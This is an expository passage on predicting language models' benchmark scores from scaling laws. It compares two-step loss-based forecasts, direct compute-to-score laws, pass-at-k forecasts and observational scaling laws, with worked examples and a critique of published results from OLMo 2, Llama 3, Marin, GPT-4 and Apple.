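| Task loss | Accuracy | Effect of a loss error of 0.02 |
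|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above the midpoint | 25.5% | 0.1 points |
| 0.2 above the midpoint | 33.9% | 1.6 points |
| At the midpoint | 62.5% | 3.75 points |
| 0.2 below the midpoint | 91.1% | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 below the midpoint | 99.5% | 0.1 points |

The forecast is least certain in the middle of the curve, where the model improves fastest and the score is most informative. An accurate forecast near the bottom may show only that the target run still scored at chance.

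Using a midpoint of 0.90 in the second step when the true one is 0.88 has the same effect on the forecast as a 0.02 error in the predicted loss. The two errors can add up or cancel, so an accurate final forecast does not prove that both steps were accurate. After the target run, the forecaster can check the steps separately by putting the measured loss into the second formula.

### Average error over many tasks

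Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three sets of web text. They used a few small ones for fitting and kept two larger ones as targets. One target had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. They accurately predicted the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which was heavily over-trained, from runs that together used about 300 times less compute.

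They also predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 benchmarks to within 1 percentage point. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs in the fit combined. The multiple would have been larger if the second step had not required a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 benchmarks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. The result therefore applies to the average score on tasks that very small models can already partly do. The team acknowledge that individual tasks can be difficult to predict. If the forecast for each of the 17 tasks were typically wrong by 4 points, and the errors were independent, the forecast of their average score would typically be wrong by only about 1 point. A later reanalysis of all 46 tasks found smooth,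 predictable improvement on only 18.

An average is still useful for comparing training recipes, where a developer wants to know which model will be better overall, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a model will acquire a particular skill.

### One benchmark over a long distance

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta extrapolated much further to predict the score of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge. Meta first found the best model size at each of several small compute budgets and related compute to these models' loss on the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast extended over four orders of magnitude in compute and slightly underestimated the final score.

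The second step included the Llama 2 models, which were much stronger than the ladder models, so only the first step had to extrapolate over the full distance. This works well for a developer with earlier models of its own, provided that the old and new models share the same relation between loss and accuracy. That was not guaranteed here, because Meta had changed its data and its tokenizer between the two generations.

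Bhagia and colleagues had much more trouble predicting the same benchmark, even though they extrapolated over a far shorter distance. They used only their small models for the second step, from loss to score. The other forecast may have done better because it was based on better evidence about the upper part of the curve, but one success on one benchmark is not enough to tell a better method from good luck. Bhagia and colleagues also point out that searching for the best model size at each budget adds considerably to the compute required.

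### Eight benchmarks from a small ladder

The OLMo 2 ladder is the most informative test of the method because Bhagia and colleagues forecast eight benchmarks separately and reported the error at each step. Their two main targets were the 7-billion-parameter model already described and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens. The whole ladder used about 1 percent of the two targets' combined compute, and the extrapolation distance to the larger target was about 200.

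Forecasts for both targets were within 2 points on four of the eight benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations). The average absolute error over all eight was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. When the team skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to N and D, the average error was more than 30 points. However, researchers at Apple later did better with a direct formula and found that predicting in two steps compounds error.

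The relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model show where the forecasts went wrong. The middle column gives the error when the second step starts from the model's measured loss instead of the predicted one.

| Benchmark | Predicted task loss | Accuracy from measured loss | Complete forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
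| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The method clearly succeeded on MMLU and HellaSwag, where both steps were accurate. The final forecast for Social IQa was almost as good, but only because two errors of more than 4 percent partly cancelled. On CommonsenseQA, the first step badly underestimated the loss, but the final forecast was only 4.2 percent off. On ARC-Challenge, the errors added up. The method predicted too high a loss on both ARC benchmarks and so underestimated the accuracy. It did no better on them with the larger target model, where the errors were 17.5 percent on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 percent on ARC-Easy.

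The forecast for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, failed for a different reason. The predicted loss was almost right, but the relation between loss and accuracy was noisy. The benchmark has only 500 questions, so even a perfect forecast of the model's underlying ability would typically differ from the measured accuracy by about 2 points.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a forecaster could check before the target run. They measured how much each benchmark's task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of one of their largest proxy runs. They included Winogrande and BoolQ, which they had left out of the main test because they were noisy. Across the ten benchmarks, this variation correlated with the error of the second step at 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.86 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

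The correlation depends largely on Winogrande, which had both the largest variation in loss and by far the largest second-step error for the smaller target, 23.7 percent. For the other nine benchmarks, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. The correlation between the variation in loss and the error of the complete forecast is also only about 0.32, even with Winogrande included. A forecaster can reasonably be more confident about a benchmark with very little noise, such as HellaSwag, but for the other benchmarks the amount of noise is of little use in predicting how far off the forecast will be.

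The team also applied the ladder to an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens with about 600 times the compute of the largest proxy run. The absolute errors were larger, but the less noisy benchmarks were again easier to predict. Bhagia and colleagues conclude that the ladder can reliably estimate the performance of much larger models. The results support that conclusion for a few large, stable benchmarks, but not for ARC-Challenge.

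### Forecasts registered before the run

Bhagia and colleagues could measure their target models' scores while comparing versions of their method, and Gadre and colleagues trained their own target models as part of their study. Both groups could therefore have favoured, even unintentionally, the choices that worked best on those models. A forecast registered before the result can be known rules this out. Marin publishes such forecasts for its large runs and lets the public follow the training live.

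Marin's Delphi suite starts with groups of models that share a compute budget, beginning at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Within each group, models with more parameters train on fewer tokens, and comparing them shows the best way to divide the budget. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that marin-community describes is an extreme case, with about one training token per parameter. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the target model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter, using 10^23 FLOP. Marin forecast this run's loss to within 0.2 percent.

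Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first step predicts a smooth metric: the log probability of each option for MMLU, and bits per byte for the two benchmarks with written answers. The second step converts that metric to accuracy or pass rate, using a sigmoid fitted to models from outside the suite. Marin could not have fitted this curve to Delphi's own small models, because a forecast at an extrapolation distance of 300 used models only up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, where scores were still near chance.

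The 0.2 percent error applies only to the loss. Marin's model descriptions give no error for the three benchmark forecasts. Those forecasts also depend on whether a given smooth score corresponds to the same accuracy in Delphi's models as in the outside models. Delphi is therefore strong evidence for the first step of the method but much weaker evidence for the method as a whole.

Marin's next registered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, and trained on a trillion tokens. Compute depends on the active parameters, so this run also took about 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026)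 puts the result within 1 percent of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

That is close, but not as close as Delphi's result. Under the refitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an ordinary model of about this scale would need almost twice the compute to lower its loss by 1 percent. The comparison is rough because a mixture-of-experts model has its own scaling law. The forecast was also too pessimistic, as Meta's was for Llama 3.

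A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, also finished within 1 percent of its loss target. It had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. According to Dial, neither run had any loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss during training. Hall recalls that the Marin team launched an earlier 32-billion-parameter model without careful tuning, ran into loss spikes and had to change the architecture partway through. A scaling law would have been of little help there, because it applies only when the run goes as planned.

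Marin's later success is partly due to caution. Dial explains that the earlier runs' evidence of stability would not have carried over to a very different design, so such a design had to offer larger advantages to be worth using. The forecasts show that a careful team can make its runs predictable, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could predict a run with an untested design.

Marin registered a forecast of its largest model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark covering many kinds of text, based on runs 300 times smaller. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026, after about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Hall wrote in September that training was in line with the predictions. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the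 team intended to keep improving the model as it trained. During the run, Marin changed the mixture of training data and increased the length of text the model reads at once. These changes make the forecast a less exact test of the scaling law. A result worse than predicted would count against the law, but a better one could come from the improvements.

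## Predicting the score directly from compute

A forecaster can also leave out the loss and fit a single curve, called a direct law, from training compute to the benchmark score. With only one fit, no error can pass from one step to the next. A direct law also suits tasks that have no obvious loss to measure, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. However, it relies entirely on extrapolating the score, whereas the two-step method relies mostly on extrapolating the loss, which is more regular.

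The best-known direct forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's results on coding problems, published in 2023 together with a forecast of the model's loss.

### GPT-4's loss

GPT-4's training run was too large for extensive tuning by trial and error, so OpenAI spent much of the project on infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably across scales. This was meant to let it learn from small runs how the large one would behave. The forecasts tested whether this had worked.

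OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on code from its internal codebase, none of which was in the training data. It fitted the usual formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models it had trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used no partial results from the run.

OpenAI describes its forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. The forecast extrapolated more than 30 times as far as Delphi's, for which Marin did publish the error. Without the error and the fitted value of c, outsiders cannot convert GPT-4's deviation from the curve into an equivalent amount of compute.

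### The forecast for HumanEval

For HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises, OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k).

E stands for the average over problems, C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and α and k are positive constants. For GPT-4, C is 1, so the forecast is α. The formula has no irreducible term, which implies that enough compute would bring every pass rate to 100 percent.

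As an invented example, suppose a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute has a mean −log pass rate of 3.0, and a model with a thousandth has 2.0. These values correspond to typical pass rates of 5 and 13.5 percent. The thousandfold increase in compute cuts the value by a third, which makes k about 0.059. Under a power law, the next thousandfold increase cuts it by a third again, to 1.33. The forecast for GPT-4 is a typical pass rate of e^−1.33, or 26 percent.

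"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which can be well below the ordinary average used in benchmarks. The forecast is fairly sensitive to the measurements. If the second model's value were 2.1 instead of 2.0, the forecast would be 23 percent, and at 1.9 it would be 30 percent.

OpenAI applied the formula only to problems that every model had solved at least once, given some large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one takes an enormous number of attempts to measure. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. HumanEval has 164 problems, so equal buckets would hold about 25 each.

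The published graph covers only the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI does not explain why, but the missing irreducible term may be part of the reason. If a few easy problems have ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, the pass rate will level off below 100 percent, and the shortfall will appear first on the problems with the highest forecasts.

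Requiring at least one success can also bias the fit. Suppose a small model's true pass rate on a problem is one in a thousand, and it gets a thousand attempts. About 37 percent of the time it will fail them all, and the problem will be excluded. Otherwise, the measured pass rate averages about 1.6 in a thousand. Small models then look better than they are, performance seems to improve more slowly with compute, and the forecast for the large model comes out too low. OpenAI does not report the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether this effect mattered.

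### What the GPT-4 forecast establishes

OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training began, so it could not have adjusted the method to fit the result. The forecasts are good evidence that a smooth coding score can follow a power law over a thousandfold increase in compute if the training method stays the same and the small models can already solve the problems occasionally.

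OpenAI's forecast for selected HumanEval problems is much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a benchmark score. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval as a whole, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's overall score. It hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in the benchmark, but did not test this on the hardest ones, which are the most relevant to a developer who wants warning of a new ability.

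Outsiders cannot check or reuse the forecast. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The graphs give compute only relative to GPT-4's, and they show the forecast for only one of the six buckets. OpenAI also conceded that a model can get worse at an individual problem as it is scaled up, and that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect task, for example, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

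It is unclear how much of the success came from the selection of problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, call for work to isolate which ways of selecting or grouping problems improve forecasts. Difficulty buckets clearly help the forecaster in one way. Within a group of similar problems, the geometric mean of the pass rates is close to the ordinary average, so the smooth score is easier to convert into the average that people want. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, also cluster tasks by difficulty, because performance improves inconsistently across tasks of uneven difficulty.

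### A direct law for whole benchmarks

A team at Apple dispensed with the selection of problems and forecast the ordinary score on whole benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use the formula

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy or pass rate and A and α are positive constants that they fit separately for each benchmark. This looks almost the same as OpenAI's formula, but OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and then averaged, while the Apple team average first and then take the logarithm. Their forecast therefore converts directly into a benchmark score.

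On multiple-choice tasks, a model that guesses still scores well above zero, so they first correct for chance:

Q′ = (Q − chance level)/(1 − chance level).

With four options and a chance level of 25 percent, an accuracy of 40 percent becomes 0.2 and 55 percent becomes 0.4. The team estimated the chance level by training ten tiny models with less than 10^17 FLOP each and averaging their scores, rather than assuming it.

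Suppose that a model scores 40 percent at 10^20 FLOP and 55 percent at 10^21. The values of −log Q′ are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies the value by 0.57. Continuing in both directions gives the whole curve:

| Training compute (FLOP) | −log Q′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.97 | 25.5% |
| 10^19 | 2.83 | 29.4% |
| 10^20 | 1.61 | 40.0% |
| 10^21 | 0.92 | 55.0% |
| 10^22 | 0.52 | 69.5% |
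| 10^23 | 0.30 | 80.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because measured accuracy on benchmarks such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as compute grows. An ordinary power law for accuracy could only flatten, so it could not fit the early steepening.

The team trained 130 models, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens. The main data mixture was three-quarters web text, with the rest divided between code and mathematical reasoning. For the main test, they used about 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance because those scores were too noisy to help.

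| Benchmark | Task | Absolute error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Hard science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
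| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likely ending | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average | | 2.0 | 4.7% |

An average error of 2 points is good, and the law worked on written answers and programs as well as multiple choice. The small error on LBPP means less, because the models solved only about 11 percent of its problems. GSM8K, where scores were around 58 percent, had the largest absolute error. A more flexible formula, whose curve can bend once, did better on half of the benchmarks but had a slightly higher average error, 2.5 points.

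These averages somewhat overstate the law's accuracy, because they mix long extrapolations with short ones. The smallest held-out model at 20 tokens per parameter took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, barely more than the largest model in the fit. According to the published list of experiments, the runs available for the fit at this ratio used more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP in total, over 80 percent of the compute for the largest target. A developer would gain little from such a forecast unless it could be made with far fewer proxy runs. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, by comparison, used about 3 percent of the compute of its 7-billion-parameter target.

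For runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β. This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula without the irreducible loss, applied to the score. They fitted it to the smaller runs with up to 80 tokens per parameter, and tested it on larger runs and on runs with 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points.

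Both versions assume that a large enough model would answer every question correctly, which cannot be true if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The team also give an extended version with a lower maximum score. The lower maximum matters most for benchmarks that the target run will nearly solve, where a few faulty questions can account for most of the remaining errors.

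The constants also hold only for one mixture of training data. When the team trained models only on C4, a web-text dataset, the law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The tests cover only pretrained models of a standard architecture, so they do not show whether the law holds after post-training.

### One step against two

Krajewski and colleagues compared their law with the two-step method on the same runs. For the two-step method, they followed Bhagia and colleagues and *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, using the loss on the benchmark's answers. They tried a straight line and an S-shaped curve for the second step.

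| Method | Absolute error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 4.7 | 6.4% |

They conclude that the second step amplifies errors from the first. They also varied the maximum compute of the runs used in the fit and counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10 percent. The direct law succeeded with smaller runs than the two-step method needed, which suggests that its advantage did not depend on one particular compute limit.

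The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same models and the same targets. The team describe the errors as averages over all twelve benchmarks, but the figures for the direct law match the average of just five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. All five are multiple-choice tests, so the result doesn't show whether predicting in one step is more accurate than predicting in two on mathematics or code.

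The two-step method may also have been at a disadvantage. Bhagia and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints and an artificial endpoint to make their second step more stable, and the Apple team do not describe using either. The Apple team report leaving out near-chance runs when they fitted the direct law, but do not mention doing so for the two-step method. They also treated the choice of loss as unimportant because nearly every candidate tracked accuracy closely in their data. That close fit does not show that the choice is unimportant, since Bhagia and colleagues removed most of their error on ARC-Challenge by switching to a different loss.

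The two-step method extrapolates worse partly because it fits the small runs worse to begin with, so compounding errors cannot be the whole explanation either. Krajewski and colleagues write that it often fits those runs better and still extrapolates worse, but in their figures its fit is worse on average, with a typical error of 1.7 points for the S-shaped version against 1.1 for the direct law.

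The OLMo 2 ladder results give another reason for doubt. On the four benchmarks the ladder shares with Apple's comparison, its relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7.2 percent over a distance of about 80. Apple's two-step version had an error of 6.4 percent over less than a tenth of that distance. The comparison is rough because the models and test formats differ, but it suggests that Apple's two-step version was not the strongest available.

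Bhagia and colleagues, by contrast, got far worse forecasts when they skipped predicting the loss. They had only 16 proxy runs, extrapolated much further, and used a different formula. Each team got better results from the method it was proposing. If the proxy runs are numerous and score well above chance, Apple's law is a sensible first choice for a target less than ten times larger than the biggest proxy run. For larger targets, the published evidence favours predicting the loss first.

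### When the model gets several attempts

Mathematics and coding benchmarks often allow a model several attempts at each problem. The score is then pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. (This k is unrelated to the exponent in OpenAI's formula.) If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass-at-100 of 63 percent. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal progress in models that rarely succeed on a single try.

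For any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the explanation that benchmarks contain many extremely hard problems. For example, a model might have a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and a 0.1 percent chance in the other half. With 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve any given problem in the easier half but would have less than a 10 percent chance of solving one in the harder half. With 1,000 attempts, that chance would rise only to 63 percent. If difficulties are spread over a wide enough range, the benchmark's average follows a power law in k.

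Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well pass-at-k can be forecast from pretraining compute. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their formula extends OpenAI's:

−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α,

with all three constants depending on k. They fitted it to the cheaper checkpoints and predicted the result of the most expensive one, which had taken about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

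On GSM8K, forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth. The relative error for 1 and 100 attempts levelled off at about 10 percent, but this is an error in the logarithm of the pass rate, so even a reliable forecast can be substantially off. If the true pass rate were 2 percent, a 10 percent error in its logarithm would put the forecast at 1.4 or 3.0 percent.

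The number of attempts also changed the shape of the curve. With few attempts, the fitted E₀ on GSM8K was about 2, which caps the pass rate at e^−2, or 13.5 percent, at any amount of compute. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on the same benchmark, though with worked-out reasoning and with some of GSM8K's training problems in its training data. The low ceiling therefore reflects Pythia's training recipe and the way the team tested it, and is weak evidence of how far models in general can improve. The fitted ceiling disappeared on GSM8K at about 100 attempts, but some of it remained on MATH even at 10,000.

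Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens. The formula fitted the existing models more closely but was not much better at predicting the largest one. They proved that the law for compute is what remains of this more detailed law when every run divides its compute in the best way. If β and γ are the exponents for parameters and tokens, the exponent for compute is

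α = 1/(1/β + 1/γ).

If β and γ are both 0.3, for instance, α is 0.15. A run that divides its compute badly between model size and training tokens falls below the curve. With these exponents, a model four times too large, trained on a quarter of the ideal number of tokens, would perform like a well-proportioned model trained with 57 percent as much compute.

The third formula in the study predicts pass-at-k from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. Its constants were by far the most stable on GSM8K, where they settled even when the fit used only models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. On MATH they were stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute, and the stability did not clearly improve predictions on either benchmark. The formula also doesn't predict the score directly from compute, because the forecaster would first have to predict the probability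 that the target model will give to the reference solutions.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a single formula to training compute and the number of attempts together:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k.

Here α is negative, since −log Q falls as compute grows. The last term lets extra attempts help large models more than small ones, as they did in the team's data. The team fitted the formula to HumanEval results from runs of less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP with up to 32 attempts. On the remaining results, which involved larger models or more attempts, the average error was 2.8 points.

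Pass-at-k is worth forecasting for its own sake if users can check answers automatically and keep one that works. If they get only one attempt, they need the success rate for a single attempt, which a good forecast for 100 attempts does not provide. Measuring pass-at-k also takes a lot of compute, since 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems require generating 1.28 million answers for every model in the fit.

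### How far a direct law reaches

OpenAI's direct forecast covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, but it predicted a smooth score on selected problems that every model could sometimes solve. Apple's forecasts predicted the scores that developers publish for complete benchmarks, but covered a factor of at most 6.7. Neither company's results show that a direct law can predict a complete benchmark over a factor of 1,000.

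Small errors in the fitted exponent matter much more over the longer extrapolation. Suppose the largest proxy run scores 5 percent on a task where random guessing scores zero. If the true exponent in Apple's formula is 0.25 and the forecaster estimates 0.225, the forecast for a run with 6.7 times the compute is 14.2 percent instead of 15.5. With 1,000 times the compute, the same error gives a forecast of 53.1 percent instead of 58.7.

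Direct fits can fail much more badly when the proxy runs score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues tried to predict the GSM8K score of Delphi's largest model, which scored 25.9 percent. When they fitted an S-shaped curve to runs with at most a thousandth of that model's compute, the forecast was 13 points too low. Including runs with up to a tenth of its compute still left the forecast 12 points too low, because every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent.

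The prediction can also be too high. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but that model solved 12 percent. Both small models had scored close to zero, and two such scores are compatible with almost any later rise.

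Apple's models avoided this problem on GSM8K largely because a tenth of their training data was mathematical reasoning. The held-out models averaged about 58 percent, more than twice the score of Delphi's largest model, with less than half its compute. The smaller models therefore also had scores high enough to fit. Apple's rule of discarding runs within 5 points of chance would have removed every Delphi run below 10^22 FLOP, and a forecaster applying it would at least have seen that too few runs remained to fit a direct law.

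## Using public models instead of one's own small runs

Marin used outside models for one step of its Delphi forecasts, while Ruan and colleagues use public models for the whole forecast. Since compute is not comparable across model families, they replace it with a measure of ability calculated from standard benchmark scores. They call the fitted formula an observational scaling law.

### Reducing eight scores to three

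Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models, meaning models without post-training, from 21 families. They used eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and XWinograd (a multilingual pronoun test). Most scores came from public leaderboards that test every model the same way.

These scores tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster needs fewer than eight numbers per model. Principal component analysis is a standard way to reduce them. If models were plotted as dots on a graph of HellaSwag accuracy against ARC-Challenge accuracy, the dots would lie near a sloping line, and a model's position along that line would be almost as informative as its two scores. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the dots are most spread out, whether there are two scores or eight.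 It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. A model's position along one of these directions is called a principal component, and is a weighted sum of its scores.

The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance in the scores, and the first three for about 97 percent. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and so measured general ability. The second contrasted mathematics and code with common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, and the third mostly reflected HumanEval.

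The 97 percent figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. The team did not rescale the scores, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more. In the first component, GSM8K has a weight of 0.55 and TruthfulQA 0.08. The figure describes only how well three numbers summarize these eight scores, and a new task may depend on something that none of the eight benchmarks tests.

### From components to a forecast

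Within a family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For Llama 2, Ruan and colleagues found

first component = 0.52 log₁₀(C/10^21) − 0.92.

The fit was close in all twelve plotted families, although some have only three or four models, which can fall near a straight line by chance. The slopes differ greatly between families. Ten times the compute raises the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta.

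To forecast a new task, the team fit an S-shaped curve from the three components to the task score, using one curve for all families. Since each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the result can also be written in terms of the scores themselves. For two-digit multiplication, Ruan and colleagues give

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-Challenge + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00,

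where p is the predicted accuracy and all scores run from 0 to 1. They left GSM8K out because it would have made an arithmetic task too easy to predict.

The last step expresses the result as Llama-2-equivalent compute, the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well on the task. For multiplication, the left-hand side of the formula equals 2.22 log₁₀(C/10^21) − 4.45 for a Llama 2 model, and solving for C gives the equivalent. Applying both formulas to the published scores of four models gives these results:

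| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted accuracy | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 72% | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43% | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 33% | 4.9 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 88% | 8.2 × 10^23 |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2, but its equivalent compute is less than a fifth of Phi-2's. A curve based on actual compute would put the two models in the wrong order. Part of Phi-2's advantage comes from its synthetic training data, and the figure for its actual compute leaves out the compute used to generate that data.

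The weights reflect correlations among the models in the fit, which a new training recipe could break, and they do not explain how models do arithmetic. The largest weight belongs to XWinograd, a test of pronouns. For three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has a weight of 34.27, while Winogrande, a similar test in English, has a weight of −7.96.

### Tests on stronger models

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of the other 30. Llama 3 70B used the most compute of those 30, 75 times as much as Llama 2 7B. They tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because many models below the usual limit already scored nearly perfectly.

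The table converts Ruan and colleagues' mean squared errors on the held-out models into typical errors in percentage points:

| Task | Curve based on compute | Curve based on components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The components clearly predict better than the compute curve, and with enough models these apparent jumps look like steep but smooth curves. However, the components have an advantage in this comparison, because using them requires each held-out model's scores on the standard benchmarks, whereas the compute curve requires only its training compute.

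The forecasts were less accurate for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, another of the supposedly emergent tasks. The team suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skill this task requires.

They also forecast how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without it. At Llama 2 7B's level, the curves give an accuracy of 17 percent with the prompting and 6 percent without it, a gain of about 10 points. At Llama 2 70B's level, the accuracies are 61 and 17 percent, a gain of 44 points. A researcher who tried the technique only on small models would greatly underestimate how much it helps large ones.

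Self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers, adds less. With five samples, the curves imply a gain of about 4 points at the 7B level and 12 at the 70B level.

### The registered forecasts

Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number worked best in most of their experiments, so the held-out results may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The registered forecasts are a cleaner test. In May 2024, they published their fitted formulas and promised to check them after four months. That September, they applied the formulas to 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

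They report accurate forecasts on the four tasks in the table, but they show the new models only on graphs and give no separate error for them. On GSM8K the forecasts were reasonable, though somewhat inaccurate for prompting without chain of thought. In both cases the components predicted performance better than compute did.

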